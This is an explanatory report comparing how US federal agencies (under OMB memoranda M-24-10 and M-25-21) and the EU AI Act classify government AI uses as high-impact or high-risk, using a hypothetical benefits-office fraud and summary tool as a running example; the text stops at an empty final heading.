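# How public agencies decide whether an AI use affects rights or safety

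## What agencies classify, and why the label matters

Public agencies use AI to sort email, translate letters, recognise faces, screen job applicants and help decide who receives benefits. Several governments hold that some of these uses need extra safeguards, such as testing beforehand or a way to appeal, and that the rest can go ahead under ordinary rules. Classification means deciding which risk tier a use belongs to. A risk tier is a group of AI uses to which the same duties apply.

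A high tier sets conditions on a use but does not forbid it. In the United States, those conditions depend almost entirely on the label. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the official definition of a high-risk use determines where agencies must apply heightened safeguards and assess impacts. The affected systems include ones that shape access to benefits, guide law enforcement priorities and manage immigration.

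The main rules are recent:

- **2019:** Canada issues its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, under which a federal department scores a system with a questionnaire.
- **December 2020:** a US executive order requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI.
- **March 2024:** the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, creates two labels for uses that need extra safeguards, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.
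- **August 2024:** the European Union's AI Act enters into force, with strict duties for "high-risk AI systems".
- **April 2025:** OMB replaces its two labels with one, "high-impact AI".

The American rules remained in force after a change of president. Donald Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under that order. OMB's 2024 memorandum stayed in place until OMB rescinded it. In Europe, the duties for the uses listed in the AI Act do not start until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so there is little European practice to examine yet.

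### Why governments classify uses

U.S. agencies classify AI use cases. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, make better decisions or give the public a particular benefit. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) uses the same definition. An agency may have many use cases for one language model, and it labels each use case separately.

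The classification of facial recognition depends on how an agency uses it. When employees unlock their work phones with their faces, the agency can report this in bulk with other everyday uses, such as scheduling meetings and sorting help-desk tickets. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum now in force, lists using biometrics to pick one person out of many in a public place as presumed high-impact, which means the label holds unless an official finds otherwise. The software may be much the same, but an employee whose phone fails to recognize them has to type in a PIN, while a person falsely matched in a railway station can be stopped by the police.

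OMB explained the reasoning behind this in its earlier memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which attributed the risk to agencies' reliance on AI outputs to inform, influence, decide or carry out what they do. There is also a practical reason, which is that agencies buy much of their AI and may have no access to the supplier's code, model or data. In that case, OMB tells them to test from the outside, for instance by querying the service and checking the outputs. Even when an agency knows little about the model, it knows how its own staff use the answers.

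European law classifies AI systems rather than use cases, but in practice the class of a listed system depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier has in mind, including the context and conditions. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces this concept to product safety law and notes that it fits ChatGPT or Copilot badly because they have no specific purpose. The American use case has the same difficulty, which is the hardest problem for any scheme that classifies by use.

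### A benefits office and its tool

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI tool that writes a short summary of each application and suggests which ones staff should check for fraud. An official reads the summary and the suggestion, then decides. The tool cannot refuse anyone a payment.

Two honest people could describe this tool differently. One might call it a reading aid that saves officials time and leaves every decision to a person, while the other might say that it selects which claimants come under suspicion and writes the first description of them that the official reads. A summary might leave out the fact that explains an odd-looking income figure. The suggestions might fall more heavily on one group of applicants, and an official with sixty files to clear that day may simply follow them. Or the tool might work well, getting money to people sooner and catching fraud that tired staff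 would have missed. Nobody can tell which of these is true from the description alone. The safeguards exist to find out, and the label determines whether they apply.

### From description to publication

Most schemes follow roughly the same sequence. Someone describes the use, applies a test, assigns a label, carries out the duties it requires, and publishes some information about the result. The American version is the easiest to follow.

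The benefits office would start by entering the tool in its agency's inventory, the published list of the agency's AI use cases. The 2025 form has fields for the problem the tool should solve, its outputs, the vendor, any personal information involved and any demographic variables the model uses. Agencies unsure whether to report a use should include it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories. Agencies may report everyday uses, such as summarising a long report, in bulk, but a high-impact use needs its own entry even if the technique is ordinary.

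The American test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. Agencies record the answer in a single multiple-choice field for whether the use is high-impact.

When an agency classifies an AI use as high-impact, it must follow what OMB calls minimum practices. Before deployment, the agency must test the tool and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool looks for gaps in the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool, train the staff who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. The agency must also, where appropriate, give staff and the public a way to comment. OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices.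 An agency must discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply. However, the agency's chief AI officer, who is responsible for its AI governance, may waive particular practices in writing, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt.

The last step is publishing the inventory. Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post public versions by 28 January 2026. They may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment. However, they answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that they themselves have found to be high-impact. If the benefits office decides that its tool is not high-impact, a reader of the inventory can learn what the tool is for and who sold it, but not whether anyone tested it.

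Agencies also sometimes fail to publish inventories at all. Langevin cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had not published the inventory required of them, although they demonstrably used machine learning.

### Who decides

In the United States, the agency that wants the tool also classifies it, and neither memorandum requires it to wait for OMB to approve the label. Under the 2024 rules, only the chief AI officer could take a use off the presumed list, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its context. The officer could not delegate this decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Since April 2025, "an appropriate agency official" may make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the finding on request. The chief AI officer can reverse it at any time, and the agency must still publish a summary where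 the law allows.

Other parts of government can influence how an agency classifies its AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to belong in that category, so such advice can matter a good deal to an agency with a borderline tool.

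Canada also leaves classification to the department that wants the system, whose staff answer the questionnaire that produces the score. A British department decides only whether its tool falls under a rule that requires it to publish a record, and that decision doesn't assign the tool to a tier.

In the European Union, the supplier makes the first assessment of whether an AI system is high-risk. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the AI Act's list counts as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A supplier who claims this exception must document the reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. In July 2026 the European Union simplified the information required for registration but kept the duty to register. An agency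 that builds its own tool counts as the supplier, so it makes the first assessment itself.

The benefits office bought its tool, so it receives the supplier's judgement of whether the tool is high-risk. The office also has a limited check of its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a public authority must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Suppliers have had to make their judgements without final guidance. The Act required guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until May.

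### Two ways to get the label wrong

An agency can err by failing to label a risky use, which then goes without safeguards, or by labeling a harmless one, which then becomes subject to the full set of duties.

When an agency fails to label a use of AI, the people it makes decisions about can be harmed. Under the 2024 memorandum, for example, an agency had to notify people when a labelled use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits or a finding that a transaction was fraudulent. The memorandum did not require it to notify a claimant whose case went through an unlabelled tool. Langevin raises a similar worry about a planned Medicare trial, in which AI would help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A wrong flag could delay or deny care that a patient needs, and the patient might struggle to challenge it. The European Parliament and Council's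 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act, warns in its recitals that bias in eligibility or risk-scoring tools can effectively keep some groups from public services.

Privacy law, discrimination law and existing rights of appeal still apply to an AI use without the label. The rules specific to AI do not, and they are often how anyone would discover that the tool had gone wrong. A claimant can appeal a refusal, but it is much harder to complain about being picked for a check if nobody has mentioned that software did the picking.

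A needless label takes up agency staff time and causes delay, so people wait longer for a service that the tool could have sped up. Policymakers in both the United States and the EU have taken this problem seriously. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new American rules, the White House promised that accountability for AI would follow existing processes for government IT without "new layers of approvals". The EU's amending law narrows the definition of a key term, "safety component", because lawmakers feared that the old one would make the high-risk class too broad. A small agency may have only a few people who can review an AI system properly. Assessing harmless tools leaves them less time for dangerous ones, so enough needless labels can weaken protection.

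A test can miss risky uses or flag harmless ones, and no test eliminates both errors. A broader test catches more risky uses but also flags more harmless ones, so how to balance the two is partly a question of values.

### The motive to choose the lighter label

When an agency labels its own tools, a needless label takes up its time and money straight away. A missed label has no immediate consequences for the agency and may never have any, because the harm falls on claimants who may not know that AI was involved. An office that considers only its own interests will therefore lean towards the lighter label. Even a programme manager acting in good faith, with a deadline and a borderline tool, has an obvious reason to find the case against the stricter label a little more persuasive.

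In the United States, one official faces both sides of this conflict, because OMB makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI adoption and for the process that decides which uses are high-impact. In Europe, the conflict falls on the seller, whose product becomes more expensive to supply if it is high-risk. Some wrong labels will be mistakes, however, so a wrong label on its own is weak evidence of motive. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes in its commentary *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* that many organisations underestimate their exposure because they look only at regulated products and overlook the Act's list of uses.

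Agencies also face pressure to choose the heavier label. A scandal over an unlabelled fraud tool would hurt an agency far more than an impact assessment would, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that label. Journalists and auditors can also attack the published summaries of findings. But these pressures come late and depend on someone outside the agency noticing.

The best argument for letting agencies classify their own uses is that they know the facts. A benefits office can observe whether an official weighs each file or just approves the tool's suggestions, while a central reviewer mostly cannot. Langevin criticizes how much discretion the 2025 memorandum gives agencies, but still thinks it appropriate for them to evaluate risk in their own ways, because the dangers of a clinical tool differ from those of a benefits tool. The objection is to each agency inventing its own procedure, because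 well-funded agencies would build proper reviews and small ones would struggle to build any.

That same knowledge makes the label hard for outsiders to check. The office that answers "no" also writes the inventory entry, and in most cases outsiders have little else to judge the answer by.

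## United States: is the AI's output a principal basis for a decision?

A US agency choosing a label must decide whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects on rights or safety. Two OMB memoranda rely on that phrase, M-24-10 of March 2024 and M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced it. The newer memorandum simplified the label, but it also changed the wording around the phrase, a change some summaries overlook. For a borderline tool, the new wording can determine whether anyone must write down a reason for not applying the label.

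Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". The output must be *a* principal basis but need not be the only one, so a decision can rest on both a machine's score and an official's own reading of the file. In M-25-21, OMB adds that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But in a footnote to the same passage, OMB allows that AI used within a process in a sensitive area may fall outside the definition because the agency does not actually base its decision on the output. OMB leaves it to the agency to decide how much reliance is enough.

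OMB does not count programs that only follow rules written by people as AI, but it covers even the simplest AI systems. A benefits office that flags claims with hand-written rules therefore owes none of the duties, while one that uses a small statistical model trained on old cases may owe all of them, even if both flag the same people. Both memoranda also exclude AI that forms part of a national security system. They govern agencies and create no rights for the public, so a claimant who thinks a label is wrong cannot use either one to challenge it.

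### Two definitions and two lists in 2024

In M-24-10 OMB defined two kinds of AI that needed safeguards:

- **Rights-impacting AI** has an output that is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision must have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities in areas such as housing and employment, or on access to critical government services.
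- **Safety-impacting AI** has an output that produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, with the potential to affect safety significantly. The definition covers human life and well-being, the climate and environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information.

The safety definition was looser than the rights definition. Potential harm was enough, and the decision did not have to concern a particular person. Software that opens a dam's gates would qualify even if it had never caused a flood.

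Agencies had to check every current and planned use against these definitions. OMB also attached two lists of fourteen purposes each and presumed that any listed use qualified. The safety list included power grids, nuclear reactors, robots, medical devices and decisions to summon first responders. The rights list included police work, immigration, housing, credit, education, employment, benefits and child protection.

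Under the 2024 rules, an AI use was presumed to affect rights or safety if the agency used the AI, or expected to, "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. This is a much lower bar than "principal basis". For example, if an immigration officer reads a risk score along with ten other documents, the score may well influence the outcome significantly without being one of the main grounds for it. The score would then be presumed to affect rights until the agency showed that it was not a principal basis for the decision.

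### One definition and one list since 2025

M-25-21 has a single class. AI counts as high-impact when an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

1. a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
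3. their ability to get critical government services or resources
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The new definition is wider than the old ones in one respect, since a decision affecting rights no longer has to concern a specific person. It is narrower in others, since it omits the climate and environment and, for safety, refers to a significant effect rather than the potential for one. The memorandum itself is the source to rely on for the definition. Langevin quotes it as covering "similarly significant effects on individuals or entities", which would leave out most of the last three items.

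OMB then names fifteen categories in which it presumes high impact:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, food safety and traffic control
- movements of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
- attack or active defence that could do the same
- the transport, design or use of hazardous chemicals and biological agents
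- the design and testing of equipment or structures whose failure would endanger people
- medical devices, diagnosis and treatment, the allocation of publicly insured care, and control of health insurance costs
- access to government facilities and their security
- enforcement of sanctions and trade controls
- blocking protected speech or limiting its reach
- law enforcement, including risk assessments of individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts and social media monitoring
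- risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country
- biometrics that pick one person out of many in a public place
- applications for critical services and benefits, decisions on them, and the detection of fraud
- the terms of federal employment, from screening to dismissal
- translation, where the reply is legally binding or the exchange directly informs a decision

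Brookings noted that the 2025 list dropped uses that concern election infrastructure and uses that copy a person's likeness without consent. The 2025 list also omits emotion detection, student monitoring, tenant screening, mortgage underwriting, the choice of whom to audit, workplace surveillance, child custody recommendations and the control of industrial emissions, all of which were on the 2024 lists. OMB did add the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams. It calls the list incomplete and tells agencies to base the final decision on the definition. A tool that decides who gets into a federal education programme can therefore still be high-impact, but the agency now has to conclude this without a listed example to prompt it.

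### A presumption with little left to presume

The sentence that introduces the 2025 list changed more than the list did. OMB now presumes that AI in these categories is high-impact if it "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", and has dropped the phrase "control or significantly influence".

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision and that decision has a significant effect. In 2024, a use that significantly influenced a listed activity was presumed to meet both conditions. Since 2025, an agency must first determine for itself that the output is a principal basis, and only the significant effect is then presumed from the list. The list therefore no longer helps with the question people argue about, which is how much the AI contributed. Hardly anyone would dispute that an arrest or a refused benefits claim has a significant effect.

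This matters in federal hiring. Pre-employment screening is on the list, but the Office of Personnel Management advised in August 2026 that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the stricter category. FedScoop reports that the office took the same view of quality checks before an offer goes out. The reasoning is presumably that a supporting tool is not a principal basis for the decision. Under the 2024 trigger, a tool that significantly influenced which applicants went forward would have carried the label from the start, and the agency would have had to make the case for removing it.

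Other passages in M-25-21 support a broader reading. OMB describes the listed categories as automatically presumed to be high-impact, and requires a written determination when an official decides that a use in them does not meet the definition. On this reading, a benefits office that considers its fraud tool only an aid must explain why in writing. On the narrower reading it need not, because the presumption doesn't apply to a tool whose output is not a principal basis for a decision. Some inventory entries are marked "presumed high-impact but determined not", so at least some agencies follow the broader reading, though an agency that prefers the narrower one can cite OMB's own wording.

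### Who may remove the label

Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could remove a presumed label. Besides the risk assessment and the report to OMB, the officer had to track each determination, reassess it after significant changes in how the agency used the AI, and certify every year that it still held. One determination could cover several applications only if they had substantially identical risk profiles.

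M-25-21 leaves this determination to "an appropriate agency official", and OMB does not define "appropriate". The memo still requires written notice to the chief AI officer, but it no longer requires a supporting risk assessment or yearly certification of determinations. It also directs agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level assess and accept risk, and encourages them to choose people accountable for the mission outcome of the use, who may well be the managers whose programmes need the tool.

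M-25-21 is unclear about whether OMB sees an agency's determination. In the body of the memo, chief AI officers provide determinations to OMB on request, but the table of actions at the end lists reporting them directly to OMB among each agency's duties. An agency could follow either passage in good faith.

### What the label requires

M-24-10 set nine minimum practices for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 sets seven for all high-impact AI. OMB removed some safeguards, but fewer than these counts suggest, because it also folded independent review into the impact assessment and merged several monitoring duties.

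| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Covers purpose, benefits, risks and data. If benefits do not meaningfully outweigh risks, the agency should not use the AI | Covers purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An official signs to accept the risk |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, with a plan for reducing risk |
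| Human review after launch | At least once a year, with fresh testing | Periodic, where feasible, with no minimum interval |
| Discrimination | For rights-impacting AI, comparison of performance across demographic groups, and action on disparities | Monitoring for breaches of civil rights law, and a description of planned measures against unlawful discrimination |
| Notice | Plain-language public notice. For rights-impacting AI, notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Public inventory entry, but no duty to notify individuals |
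| Choosing a human instead | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Appeal | For rights-impacting AI, human consideration and remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |

The loss of notice probably hurts the people affected most, because someone who does not know that software played a part in a refusal has little reason to ask for the review that M-25-21 still provides for. The opt-out always had large gaps. In 2024 OMB excused agencies from offering one where they used the AI solely to deal with fraud, cyberattacks or criminal investigations.

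M-25-21 also has an exemption for pilots, which M-24-10 did not. In 2024 an agency could skip the minimum practices only to evaluate a product it might buy or to run the controlled tests that the practices themselves required. Any use in real-world conditions had to comply. Since 2025 a pilot on real cases is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months. That makes sense for a rule covering everything from weather models to asylum files, but a pilot can affect many people before the exemption ends.

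A waiver, unlike a determination, keeps the high-impact label in place and excuses the agency from one or more practices. Only the chief AI officer may grant one, in writing, after a risk assessment of the specific system. The officer must find that compliance would either increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB gave the same two grounds in the same words in 2024, although Langevin calls the current standard more permissive. M-24-10 also required a public summary of each waiver, although Brookings suggests that publication is new. In both versions the officer must certify waivers yearly and report them to OMB within 30 days. Since 2025 it has therefore been harder for an agency to waive one practice openly than to remove the label, which lifts all of them.

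OMB has moved the compliance deadline more than once. Its draft of the 2024 rules gave agencies until 1 August 2024. After complaints that this was too soon, it settled on 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year for uses that could not feasibly comply. Those duties had applied for about four months when OMB replaced them. The current rules, M-25-21, gave agencies 365 days, which ended on 3 April 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses that date in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), though Brookings puts the deadline at 15 April. HHS promised to stop using any high-impact tool that missed the deadline.

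### Why OMB prefers a test to a fixed list

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft in November 2023, received 208 submissions on it and answered them in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of consequential decisions, and others wanted graded tiers, as in the European Union. OMB rejected both. It argued that no list could cover the work of the whole federal government while the technology kept changing, and that risk depends too heavily on context for one label to fit a use at every agency. It also thought a single threshold was simpler than several tiers. OMB also cited context when it refused a separate request to fold the AI rules into the government's security approval for cloud services. It gave the example of a program that summarises text, which needs very different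 tests depending on whether it summarises news articles or reviews applications for veterans' benefits.

The case for the principal-basis test is strongest at an agency like HHS, because most of its work touches on health and a list by subject alone could cover much of it. HHS reported 271 AI uses in 2024 and expected nearly twice as many the next year. The department welcomes recent advances such as programs that take notes during a doctor's visit and programs that sort through possible targets for new drugs. Other medical tools can directly affect a patient's treatment. If the department had to run an impact assessment and an independent review for every use that touched on medicine, reviewers could spend much of their time on things like note-taking software. The principal-basis test lets them focus on the tools that treatment depends on, and patients benefit from the harmless ones sooner.

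The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) directs chief AI officers to promote the adoption of lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. The principal-basis test remains useful as technology changes because it does not depend on any particular technology. The same question applies to reliance on a 2026 language model and on a 1990s credit score. The people who work with officials are best placed to know how far those officials rely on an output.

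These are good reasons, but they hold best where reliance is easy to see. If the software sends a refusal letter by itself, its contribution is clear. If a person signs the letter, whether the output is a principal basis for the decision depends on staff habits, which can change even when the software stays the same. New staff may check every summary against the file, while experienced staff may stop checking. M-24-10 required a chief AI officer to reassess a determination when the conditions of use changed significantly. M-25-21 requires this for waivers but not for determinations, so a determination that was correct at first can stand for years even if staff habits change.

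Some commenters also thought that chief AI officers would have too much power to waive the safeguards, and OMB responded by adding the yearly certification and the public summary. Others asked OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. It declined, saying that it already had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to those penalties in advance.

### How agencies apply the test

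Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found about twenty of these plans. Most agencies followed OMB's definition and put the chief AI officer in charge, but some built more elaborate procedures around the definition than others. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, FedScoop could find neither a compliance plan nor an AI strategy. Two agencies with missing documents cited that autumn's government shutdown.

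One of the more detailed procedures is in the Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025):

1. The branch of the department that wants the tool enters it in a central database and makes a first assessment.
2. The chief data and AI officer reviews that assessment, mainly against OMB's presumed categories.
3. If the use may be high-impact, the officer consults a committee of senior staff in safety, security, privacy and civil rights.
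4. The officer makes the final determination and records it in the database. The branch may appeal to the department's AI governance board.

This means someone other than the office that wants the tool decides its label, which OMB does not require. The officer must also clear each high-impact tool before it goes live, and each one must have a non-AI process to fall back on. The weakness is that the officer reviews a tool before the project gets access to the department's testing environment, when nobody has yet used it on real work, so the finding rests on how the sponsor expects staff to use it. The right of appeal also favours the sponsor, because a label that seems too strict can be appealed to the board, while one that is too lenient will come up there only if the committee raises it in its regular reports. However, the committee must approve every AI use before deployment, whatever its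 label, so a mistake at the second step can still come to light.

The Department of Energy uses a checklist to help staff decide whether an AI use is high-impact. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), a working group from across the department wrote the checklist, and the chief information officer's staff ask for a completed copy when they review AI purchases. This lets them identify high-impact uses before the department buys a tool, but it would miss tools that staff build themselves and new uses of tools the department already owns. For those, the department relies on offices to report their own uses, mostly in the yearly inventory. When the plan was published, the department had not yet developed a process for uses that arise between inventories.

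At the Department of Labor, two offices have to agree. According to Kuppa's *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (2025), the chief AI officer's staff first analyse a use with the people who want it, then take the findings to the department's lawyers and to its civil rights, disability, privacy, personnel, data and procurement offices. They record the outcome on an Impact Assessment Form, which both sides sign for high-impact uses. If they cannot agree, the department does not authorise the tool, an unusually cautious default. If the chief AI officer's own staff helped to build a tool, an outside auditor checks compliance. Kuppa still writes of sorting "safety or rights impacting" uses into the high-impact class, so Labor's process kept the 2024 vocabulary after OMB dropped it. Langevin notes that the completed forms do not appear to be public.

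Some other agencies had less in place. Six months before the deadline, HHS still planned to develop clear metrics for judging whether a use might be high-impact, and a procedure for waivers. According to Langevin, the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, had a governance group that was still working out its procedure. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, has a dedicated AI safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. M-25-21 would allow one agency to send a tool to a committee and another to have a single official assess the same tool with a form.

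### The benefits office's tool under the test

The benefits office's tool summarises applications and suggests which ones staff should check for fraud. OMB applies the duties to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole computer system around them, and tells agencies to look at the AI's specific output. The office can therefore classify the two jobs separately, and it should, because the results differ.

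If officials choose whom to check mainly from the tool's suggestions, the output is clearly a principal basis for that choice. The office could still argue that a check has no significant effect. That may be true if the check only means a second look at the same papers, but if payments stop until it is over, a claimant can miss the rent. The 2025 list includes fraud detection in government services, so the effect is presumed to be significant. An official who wanted to exclude the suggestions from the high-impact category would have to explain in writing why the effect is slight.

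The summary is harder to classify because an official who reads it and decides whether to pay may or may not open the application behind it. It is a principal basis for the decision if officials rarely open the application, whatever their job description says, but not if they read the file every time and use the summary to find their way around it. Under M-24-10, the summary would probably have fallen under the presumption because it significantly influences a benefits decision, and only the chief AI officer could have exempted it. Under M-25-21, an official can conclude that staff make the decision and, on the narrower reading, leave no record of having considered the matter.

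The facts needed to answer the question are not hard to get. The office's system may already record how often officials open the original application and how long they spend on it. A supervisor could plant errors in a sample of summaries and count how many are still uncorrected when officials make a decision. A pilot would be a good time to collect these figures, before the office has to choose a label, but OMB does not require the office to collect them.

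## European Union: is the purpose on a list set by law?

In the European Union, the label depends first on the purpose for which the supplier sells the system. Anyone can look this up, whereas the US label depends on how far officials rely on an AI's output, which is hard to know without watching them work. If the purpose is on a list in the AI Act, the system is high-risk unless the supplier shows that it fits one of four exemptions, which take into account the system's influence over decisions.

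### Regulated products

Article 6 of the Act has two routes into the high-risk class. One is for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. According to the European Commission, this route applies only if the AI is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. This route might apply when a public hospital buys software that reads scans. The four exemptions do not apply to this route.

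The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, narrowed the product route. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes. AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that groups a lift's passengers to shorten the wait would therefore normally not be a safety component, but software that checks whether the doors are clear would be. The European Parliament and Council also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

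### The eight areas of Annex III

Public bodies will mostly deal with the other route, Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The table follows the headings in the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
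| Education | Admissions, marking, judging which level of education suits a person, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting staff, and managing them afterwards, including promotion and dismissal |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits and services, credit scores, pricing of life and health insurance, handling of emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Estimating who may become a victim, lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence, predicting offending, profiling during investigations |
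| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment of people who want to enter or stay, help with asylum, visa and residence applications, identifying people other than by checking travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges or arbitrators with facts and law, influencing elections |

An AI system can be used in one of these areas without being high-risk. A program that plans school bus routes is used in education, but its purpose is not on the list. The Commission treats the list as exhaustive, unlike OMB's list.

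Most entries about public authorities also cover contractors acting for them. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, the benefits entry protects people, not companies, so it does not cover a tool that checks firms' claims for reimbursement. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A listed use may still be illegal under data protection law or a national statute.

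The European and American lists differ in places. Annex III includes emotion recognition and the monitoring of students in tests, both of which OMB dropped from its list in 2025. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when the exchange directly informs a decision, while the Commission would exempt a tool that translates benefit applications.

A closed list can also treat similar tools differently. Recital 59 of the Act excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the law enforcement entries, so a tool that picks taxpayers for an audit might not be classed as high-risk, while a very similar tool that picks benefit claimants is.

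The Commission can change the list within limits set by Article 7. It may add a use only inside the eight existing areas, since a ninth would need new legislation, and only if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It must consider how much people depend on the outcome, how much power the user of the system holds over them, and whether the harm can be reversed. It may remove a use that no longer poses significant risks if doing so does not lower overall protection.

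### Four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording on the European Commission's site. This sets a lower threshold for safeguards than the American test, because an output can influence a decision materially without being a principal basis for it. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft guidelines:

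- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scans into text or spotting duplicates. It may file visa papers into fixed folders, but it loses the exemption if it ranks them, marks some as less useful or suggests what to do next.
- The system improves the result of work that a person has already finished. It may polish a decision or flag contradictions in it. It may not offer a substantially different result or alter anyone's legal position.
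- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may show that a teacher's marking is inconsistent, or that an eligibility decision differs from earlier ones in similar cases. The official must have finished the assessment first, and nobody may revise it on the strength of the output without a proper human review.
- The system does a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing, searching or finding the law that applies. If it evaluates the particular case or recommends a result, it has gone beyond preparation.

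The Commission wants suppliers to read these conditions narrowly. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. Having an official sign off the result does not remove the label either. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be odd if promising oversight exempted a system. The Commission accepts human involvement only as evidence that the system's task is minor.

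However, its own examples rely quite heavily on that evidence. A program that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A program that summarises an interview with an applicant is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. As in the United States, the question is whether busy staff really do check, but here the supplier has to answer it for offices it may never have visited.

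### Profiling always counts

A listed system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling, a term taken from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems are automated, so a supplier only needs to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates people.

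Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction. Customs software that scores shipments by route and contents is not profiling either, since it assesses goods. A harder example from the Commission is a program that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It could be exempt as pattern detection, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters who held the interviews, which counts as profiling even though they are not the people it was built to help select.

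Under the rule, a listed system that scores people for risk is high-risk even if officials give the score little weight. For a large group of tools, this removes the need to argue over how much they influence decisions.

### The benefits office's tool under the list

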